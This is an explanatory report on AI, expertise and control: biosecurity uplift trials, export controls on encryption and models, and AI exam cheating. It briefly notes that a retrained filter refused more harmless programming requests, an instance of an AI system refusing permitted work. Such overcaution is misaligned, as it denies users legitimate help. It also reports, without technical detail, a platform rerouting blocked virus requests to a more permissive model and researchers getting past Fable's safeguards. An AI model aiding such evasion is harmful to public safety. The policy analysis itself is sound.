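Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises two kinds of objection to AI. The first is that beginners cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong. The reanalysis supports this, since nearly half of the people who requested materials ended up using the wrong ones, but the objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes. The second is that even perfect instructions do not give anyone manual skill, a working team or the experience to adapt a method to a different laboratory. Better text does little to change that, and the trials have barely tested it because Active Site provided the laboratory and tested people individually.

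The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Jia and colleagues ask whether one person could learn to produce a pathogen. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether a group could produce a usable weapon, and criticizes most assessments for stopping at the first stage. A reader could accept both answers and still be unsure how worried to be, because that depends on how much harm someone could do without completing the later stages, which neither article settles.

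SecureBio's scientists want biosecurity officials to stop treating inexperience as a safeguard, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to make expertise harder to assemble, partly through export controls, which delay secret programmes by forcing them to use ill-matched equipment. International inspections could help even when inspectors find nothing. The prospect of an inspection or a police visit led people in Iraq, the Soviet Union and the Aum Shinrikyo cult to halt work, move equipment or possibly destroy stocks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is wary of regulating AI on the basis of worst cases and would rather observe what scientists can actually do with it, and more trials would be useful to both sides.

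### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Automation could weaken the skill barrier by letting people request experiments they do not know how to perform. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment.

Other people still need laboratory skill. They built the laboratory, prepared and refilled its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work this way. For now, the skill has moved from the customer to the laboratory's operator, who can refuse a request and so could serve as a checkpoint, much like a DNA supplier.

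AI developers are also working on the judgement that laboratory work requires. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The company wrote that existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations common in ordinary laboratory work. Recognising what went wrong in a messy result is near the middle of SecureBio's scale, among the skills that take people weeks or months to learn. If AI becomes good at this, beginners will have less need for a mentor.

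### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts).

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
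|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the work best but were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so this may be chance. But we would also expect this result if experienced people forget how much they know, which is roughly what writers on tacit knowledge have argued.

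The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate. The estimates also moved closer together, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, and people often move towards a group's view for reasons other than evidence.

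When the institute asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The forecasters evidently thought that other barriers would still stop many people, or that much of the risk had little to do with novices.

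The forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They gave these figures before SecureBio and RAND found how much of the failure at one task came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. The forecasts now look low, although the same people had been too optimistic about AI once before.

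### Working scientists who use AI

Most of this research is about novices, but the publicly known cases of worrying AI use involve people who already have laboratory skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not assert that anyone meant harm.

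Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. In one, Anthropic's filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more dangerous, and the platform the researchers were using then arranged to send such requests to a rival's more permissive model. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning work on adapting an animal virus to mammals, but the filters limited the conversation to Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning. In a third, one of Anthropic's stronger models drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

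Anthropic's filter let through the third application and most of the toxin work because the company built it to keep novices from information about known weapons capable of catastrophe. These users were professionals working on new compounds or on questions with obvious medical uses. The filter thus relied on dangerous users being novices, just as a metal detector relies on guns being made of metal.

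Outside experts disagreed about how alarming the cases were. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models (The New York Times, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who was more cautious. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are ordinary reasons to study them, and the US military funds similar research to protect its troops. The scientists hid their identities, perhaps because they were working on a weapons programme, or perhaps only because they wanted a tool that their country could not buy.

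Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Anthropic said that the cases do not show an imminent threat. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can see only its own platform, so nobody can tell from them how common such use is.

The company wrote that tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for current models. It concluded that content filters are not enough and that developers should give their strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. DNA suppliers reached much the same view about customers years ago. Gounder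 also quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who praised the company for spotting these cases and making them public, but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks of this kind.

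## Export controls on technology and know-how

Governments use export controls to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from foreign states and groups they distrust. Anyone sending a controlled item abroad needs a licence, which officials can refuse. In the United States, the State Department licenses military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A precision machine tool, for example, can shape parts for cars or missiles.

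Both sets of rules cover information as well as goods. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common control lists, defines technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. This information can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance. It is controlled only if it gives a controlled item the performance for which the item is controlled, so a metalworking textbook does not need a licence just because missiles contain metal. Exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military user in a country under a UN arms embargo.

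An export can take place entirely inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the EAR's rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR restricts military data in a similar way. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly for giving two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to data from an Air Force drone project.

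Export controls rely on several practical barriers that licensing officers do not check. They work best when few companies can make the item and those companies are in countries that cooperate. For instance, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. Goods must also cross a border, where customs officers can inspect them, and inspectors can later visit the buyer to check that the goods are where they should be. Know-how has mostly travelled with people, who need visas and employers.

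Information in a computer file can leave a country without passing through border checks and without an expert to carry it. SIPRI notes that such transfers are much less visible to the authorities, who have to rely on methods such as audits and digital forensics. Some researchers and companies don't realise that they are exporters.

### Published information and AI answers

The EAR does not cover most information that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is exempt once somebody has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also lists exemptions for fundamental research and for what universities teach in their ordinary courses.

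The exemption for published information protects science and free speech, and licensing what a foreign government can read in a library would achieve little. But the exemption is easier to tolerate if published information is of limited use to untrained readers, who must find it, understand it and fit it together. Young physicists at Livermore did this for a nuclear weapon design in the 1960s, but they had doctorates and took about three years.

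The Commerce Department generally doesn't control the export of published material, but it makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that someone can feed straight into a machine to make a gun or its frame. The gun files became important after the Liberator pistol. In both cases a computer can use the information directly, and the person running it need not understand it.

An AI system can do much of the work of finding technical information and fitting it together for its user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers some of what these systems produce. The ITAR and EAR define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with plain questions, without trying to defeat any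 safeguards. An expert who had judged for the State Department whether information was controlled took part. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but not how much a foreign weapons programme would gain.

The article gives three reasons why the exemption may not cover such answers. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. Some of its training data may not meet the legal definitions of public information, which are narrower under the ITAR than under the EAR. And a private answer to one user is not a publication.

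The last reason seems weak on its own, because a private letter that copies out a library book still contains published information. The reason matters only when the answer contains something new, which leads back to the first reason. The exemption does not define how much combining makes information new. A summary of three public papers surely should not need a licence, but a working design that fills the gaps between them might.

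The ITAR goes further than the EAR in one respect, because an American who helps a foreigner design or build a weapon may be providing a "defense service" that needs approval, even if all the information involved is public. The rule reflects the fact that expert help can be more useful than the documents it draws on, which is also the main worry about chatbots. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answer can be a defense service.

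If a model's answer counts as an export, Just Security's article concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that built the model and gave the user access, and civil penalties can apply even if the user tricked the model. But classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which the company often cannot verify. Blocking every topic on the control lists would make the models much less useful for ordinary engineering. When the article appeared, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance. The article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models can already provide.

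### How the United States lost control of encryption

The US government spent much of the 1990s trying to control the export of encryption software, which anybody could copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, it was made and used mainly by governments, banks and a few specialist manufacturers. The United States put it on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

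Export controls on encryption depended on expertise being rare and on machines having to be shipped. Academic researchers began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, and personal computers later made special machines unnecessary, but the law still treated an encryption program on a floppy disk as a munition.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. PGP kept spreading during the investigation, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already abroad.

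The controls had more effect on companies, which had products to sell and lawyers to advise them. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export software with 40-bit keys. An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using computers at universities and research institutes. In January 1997, a Berkeley student solved another 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours.

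At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could now export products with 56-bit keys for two years, provided they promised to develop "key recovery", a means for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official American standard since 1977, also used 56 bits. In July 1998 EFF, the digital-rights group, showed how little protection that gave. It had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine could try roughly 90 billion keys a second, which gives these times for a complete search:

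| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (early export versions) | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits (American versions) | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The US government had eased export controls on encryption that a non-profit group could break in under three days. A foreign bank had no reason to buy it when other suppliers sold stronger encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

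Programmers also challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995 with EFF's help. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals court panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The panel's well-known ruling therefore never became binding precedent. Another programmer, Philip Karn, lost a similar case at trial after the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but not of a disk containing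 the same code.

The Commerce Department dropped most of the controls in January 2000. After a one-time technical review, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost any buyer, except in embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Programmers could post source code publicly if they told the government where it was. Foreign competition and pressure from American software companies probably did more to cause this change than the courts did, although the government had good reason not to wait for the larger panel's ruling.

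Certain products, and some tools for breaking encryption, still require a review before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security still states on its website that a printed book of encryption source code is outside the rules while the same code in electronic form is subject to them, although published code can qualify for an exemption. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted weak, export-grade encryption, which exposed American users along with everyone else.

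The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption. For most of the 1990s, ordinary foreign customers of American software had weak encryption or none, which was somewhat useful to intelligence agencies that collect messages in bulk. But a spy or terrorist who looked for strong encryption could get PGP from 1991.

### From chips to model weights

Recent controls on AI began with hardware in October 2022, when the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how the controls then extended to models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which for the first time put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing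 power can run a copy of the model.

The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excluded models whose developers had published the weights, and closed models less powerful than the best published one. Like the exemption for published information, it left whatever was already available uncontrolled, and the range of uncontrolled models would have grown with each release.

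In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that officials had promised a replacement without saying what it would contain.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

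Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time.

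The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that much weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. The government published no comparable evidence.

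Commerce had regularly used the same legal tool, a private "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement on a company at once, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that an employer might unintentionally export a controlled model if an internal tool passed a foreign colleague's request to it.

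Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the government could control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of it. Weights fit export law best, but they never leave the developer's servers when a customer uses a model online, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff. Some answers arguably count as technology under export law. The June letter controlled all use, which is the hardest of the three to justify.

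Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal difficulty. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce did not yet have that power. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

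Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a rival model, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel in ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The comparison is persuasive about the law as written, but it does not settle whether Congress should change it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may have nothing left to decide.

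In the meantime, Commerce had let selected American organisations use Mythos again from June 26. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. Both versions were available again on July 1. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

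Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised a "voluntary framework" for such releases in early August but did not publish it. The export control list for machine tools, by contrast, is public. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

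Some arguments from the encryption years have returned. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. People could read Bernstein's code and learn from it, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, so it is harder to argue that weights are speech, though a chatbot's answers look much more like speech.

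### The dispute over distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. Developers commonly do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. It weakens any control on weights, because a rival may obtain part of a model's ability without having a copy of the weights.

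As Harvard Law Review notes, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by systematically querying them. The US government has made the same complaint about Chinese developers. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) accuses Washington of a double standard for treating training on the world's writing as fair use when American companies do it, but training on American models' outputs as an attack when Chinese companies do it. This is a good point about fairness and copyright, but it has less force as an objection to export controls, which have always deliberately treated countries differently.

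### Smuggled chips

People smuggle AI chips even though chips should be easier to control than models, since few companies can make the best ones and somebody has to carry each one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

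The think tank's range is wide because smugglers do not report their sales. The largest AI data centres of 2024 held around 100,000 such chips, so the middle estimate would more than fill one of them. That is a serious breach of the controls, but buyers are still worse off than under free trade, because smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support and it may be hard to get enough matching ones in one place. The prosecutions also show that chip smuggling leaves physical evidence, which breaches of software export controls rarely do.

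### Delay, or no control at all

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best case for imperfect export controls in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that they delay secret programmes by leaving them with ill-matched equipment. The scientists then have to do more research, which exposes what they don't know and can stop a programme altogether. She therefore wants more help for countries with weak export controls.

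*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes nearly the opposite view of software. It argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers or a warehouse to inspect, and that an online AI model has none. This goes too far, since Anthropic cut off users worldwide within hours. A model on a company's servers has a checkpoint that PGP never had, because every request must go through the company. But Anthropic lacked a way to tell one user from another. DNA suppliers can do this, though they have far fewer customers, and AI companies could do it for their most dangerous features.

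Publishing a model's weights removes the checkpoint. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that the developer then loses control but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power. Chip controls would do much less to stop a small group that needs only one copy and modest hardware.

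A control on one company's model is of little use, even if perfectly enforced, when an equivalent is available elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) gives this as the reason the June order was so hard to sustain, and controls on encryption had the same problem by 1999. How long a control lasts depends on how quickly somebody outside it can supply a substitute. This has taken many years for advanced chipmaking machines, but for a model it takes only until a rival releases one with comparable abilities. The delay is therefore useful mainly to people who can use the time to prepare, such as software companies repairing flaws before attackers can find them.

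AI could also shorten the delays that controls on goods still cause. Part of the extra work that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is finding out why ill-matched equipment does not work, and a model that diagnoses faults well might help. She expects such help to go mainly to people who are already experts, and they would still have to test the advice in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much time a restricted programme would save.

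## Licensing exams and professional licences

Professional licences restrict who may give expert help. Most countries require a licence to practise medicine or audit a large company's accounts, and getting one usually means passing an exam. A licensing board cannot watch every doctor at work, so it checks answers to questions. Right answers show that someone is fit to practise only if the candidate produced them, producing them takes understanding, and people with that understanding go on to practise safely. AI makes right answers available to people who don't understand them, so it now matters much more whether the candidate produced them.

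### Who produced the answers

Exam bodies used to prevent outside help mainly by putting candidates in a room with an invigilator. When the pandemic closed exam rooms in 2020, many bodies let candidates sit exams at home while somebody watched them through a webcam.

Cheating predates remote exams and AI. In 2022 the accountancy firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because some of its auditors had shared answer keys to cheat on the ethics exams they needed for their licences.

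The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, has largely abandoned remote exams. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA stopped selling remote on-demand exams in November 2025 in countries where it has exam centres, and moved its scheduled exams into those centres from March 2026. The FAQ cites concern about security "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated too quickly for safeguards to keep up, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that ACCA saw the rapid rise of AI tools as a "tipping point".

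The LSAT, the American law school admission test, made the same move, although it is not a licensing exam. Candidates had been able to choose between home and a test centre since August 2023. From August 2026 nearly all of them must go to a centre, with exceptions for some medical needs and for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours away. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, gives security as the main reason and also expects fewer technical failures. That announcement does not mention AI either. WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026) refers to international services that helped people cheat on the remote test, and the ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to events in mainland China. The change is therefore good evidence that remote testing was vulnerable, but it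 does little to show that AI was the cause.

Neither body said how many people it had caught. The closest figure comes from Krinsky, who said that remote candidates are about 40% of LSAT takers but account for most "score holds", which delay a result while staff look into it. If "most" means more than half, a remote candidate is at least 1.5 times as likely to face a hold as someone at a test centre. But a hold reflects only a suspicion, and remote sessions may trigger more false ones.

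Some licensing bodies went back to exam rooms for reasons other than AI. Most American states were holding bar exams, the licensing exams for lawyers, in person again by 2022, before ChatGPT came out. California let many candidates sit a new bar exam remotely in February 2025, but the software failed so badly that the state's supreme court ordered an in-person exam for July.

Companies that sell remote testing disagree with the retreat from remote exams. Dalrymple (2026), writing for the testing company PSI in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair*, argues that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without making results less trustworthy. PSI has an interest in saying so, but its point about access is sound. ACCA itself still allows remote exams in countries where it has no centre, so it evidently prefers some extra risk to shutting those students out.

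Candidates can use AI to cheat even when they sit an exam in person. In November 2026 the top scorer in South Korea's licensing exam for tax accountants admitted using AI to get answers in the exam room. Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*, reports that he got 159 of 160 questions right in the first stage. Four proctors had noticed nothing suspicious, and the agency that runs the exam at first said it had no concrete evidence of cheating. Others in the profession became suspicious because he had publicised his nearly perfect score. He also admitted cheating in the first stage of the exam for certified public accountants. Ganglani (2026), in *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal*, reports that the finance ministry was moving to suspend his qualification and that Korean law bars people who cheat from retaking an exam for five years.

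Cases that come to light this way are the conspicuous ones, so they are weak evidence of how common such cheating is. Han (2026), in *From metal detectors to eyeglass checks, US exams confront AI cheating*, found few public reports of cheating with smart glasses on major American exams, and notes that this could mean the security works, that staff miss violations, or that exam bodies don't report them. Test centres for American medical and accountancy exams already search candidates with metal detectors and inspect their glasses, and one large operator repeats the whole search after every break.

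Such checks are harder to impose on a whole country's teenagers. After the tax accountant's confession, South Korea's education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, announced that staff would inspect every pair of glasses at that week's national college entrance exam. He resigned within days of the exam, Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *South Korean Education Minister Resigns After Backlash Toward Anti-AI Measures*.

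### Right answers without understanding

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the company said the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Its score was 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used the exam.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, showed that the percentile came from a flattering comparison. The comparison group was people who took the exam in February, many of whom were trying again after failing in July and tend to score lower. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

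| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | |
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays, so even the 298 may be too high. The correction matters less for exam security than for judging whether GPT-4 could write like a good lawyer, because a candidate only needs to pass, and a model around the middle of those who passed is good enough to do so.

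The weakness in essays did not last long. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (Blair-Stanek and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model earned three A+ grades and nothing below a B on eight final exams from the University of Maryland's law school. In medicine, ChatGPT scored around the pass mark on the US Medical Licensing Examination in tests at the start of 2023, and by August 2025 the company OpenEvidence reported a perfect score for its system. Those models are now more than a year old, but the South Korean case gives a more recent result from an actual exam. The cheat got full marks in three subjects, including introductory tax law, where most candidates averaged about 30 out of 100.

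AI can now produce the right answers without a person who understands the subject. An exam can still measure understanding when candidates work without help, because people who don't know the law, for example, usually can't write a good essay about it. AI undermines unsupervised tests, such as take-home papers and the online courses that professionals complete to keep their licences.

A high score is harder to interpret when the candidate is an AI system. Examiners can ask about only a small part of medicine, so they assume that people who know that part usually know the rest. People learn in a fairly predictable order, so a student who can manage a rare hormone disorder can almost certainly take a blood pressure reading. AI models do not learn in that order, and their training text can include practice questions. Exam questions also give the model the relevant facts in the correct terms,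 and beginners like those in the Active Site trial may not.

### From exam scores to safe practice

There is some evidence that human doctors' exam scores predict later complaints against them. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a Canadian exam in which actors play patients. Those with the lowest communication scores later received more complaints.

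The United States dropped its own exam with actors playing patients in January 2021, after suspending it during the pandemic. The remaining parts of the national medical licensing exam are computer-based, the format that suits AI best. But states also require a medical degree and at least a year of supervised work in a hospital, where senior doctors can see how a trainee treats patients.

AI's most impressive recent result comes from a test more demanding than the licensing exam. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order, whereas an exam question presents all the facts at once. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system was right 83% of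 the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The second comparison is probably more relevant to everyday medicine, and the AI system's lead is still very large.

The study tested diagnosis under conditions that differ from ordinary practice, so it does not measure how well a system would practise medicine. The simulated patients answered every question, while real patients forget things, misdescribe their symptoms or leave out embarrassing details. Each of the journal's cases ends in a confirmed diagnosis, but many people who see a general practitioner have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases could do well on these cases and still send healthy people for needless tests. The physicians were also working outside their usual conditions, since a generalist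 would normally call a specialist about a baffling case. The study did not test other parts of the job, such as persuading a patient to take a drug or noticing a week later that it isn't working.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) measured one of these gaps. In the study, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the answer. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Even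 so, it shows that a good exam result does not guarantee useful advice.

### Laws against unlicensed advice

American states make it an offence to practise law or medicine without a licence. Courts applying these laws have always had to distinguish advice from information. In the 1960s lawyers in New York tried to stop sales of Norman Dacey's *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms with instructions. In 1967 the state's highest court ruled that publishing it was not practising law, because a book sold to the general public is not advice to a particular person about a particular problem.

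That distinction worked because tailored advice took a trained person's time. A chatbot can now tailor an answer to anyone who describes a problem, at almost no cost. Export law's exemption for published information has the same problem. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles, points out that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume a licensed human issues each prescription. Some states have responded with laws that reserve licences for humans. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from using titles or wording that imply a healthcare licence.

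So far, regulators have had more success against false advertising than against unlicensed practice. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. A law firm sued it for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown it had been harmed. The following year the FTC accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

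Lawyers benefit from rules that keep competitors out, so they are not neutral judges of how strict the rules should be. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For many of them, the alternative to a chatbot is no advice. But someone who cannot afford a lawyer may also be unable to spot a chatbot's bad advice or recover from following it.

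Several states have regulated the use of AI in therapy. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for administrative work, but may not leave treatment decisions or therapeutic conversations to it. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental healthcare. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

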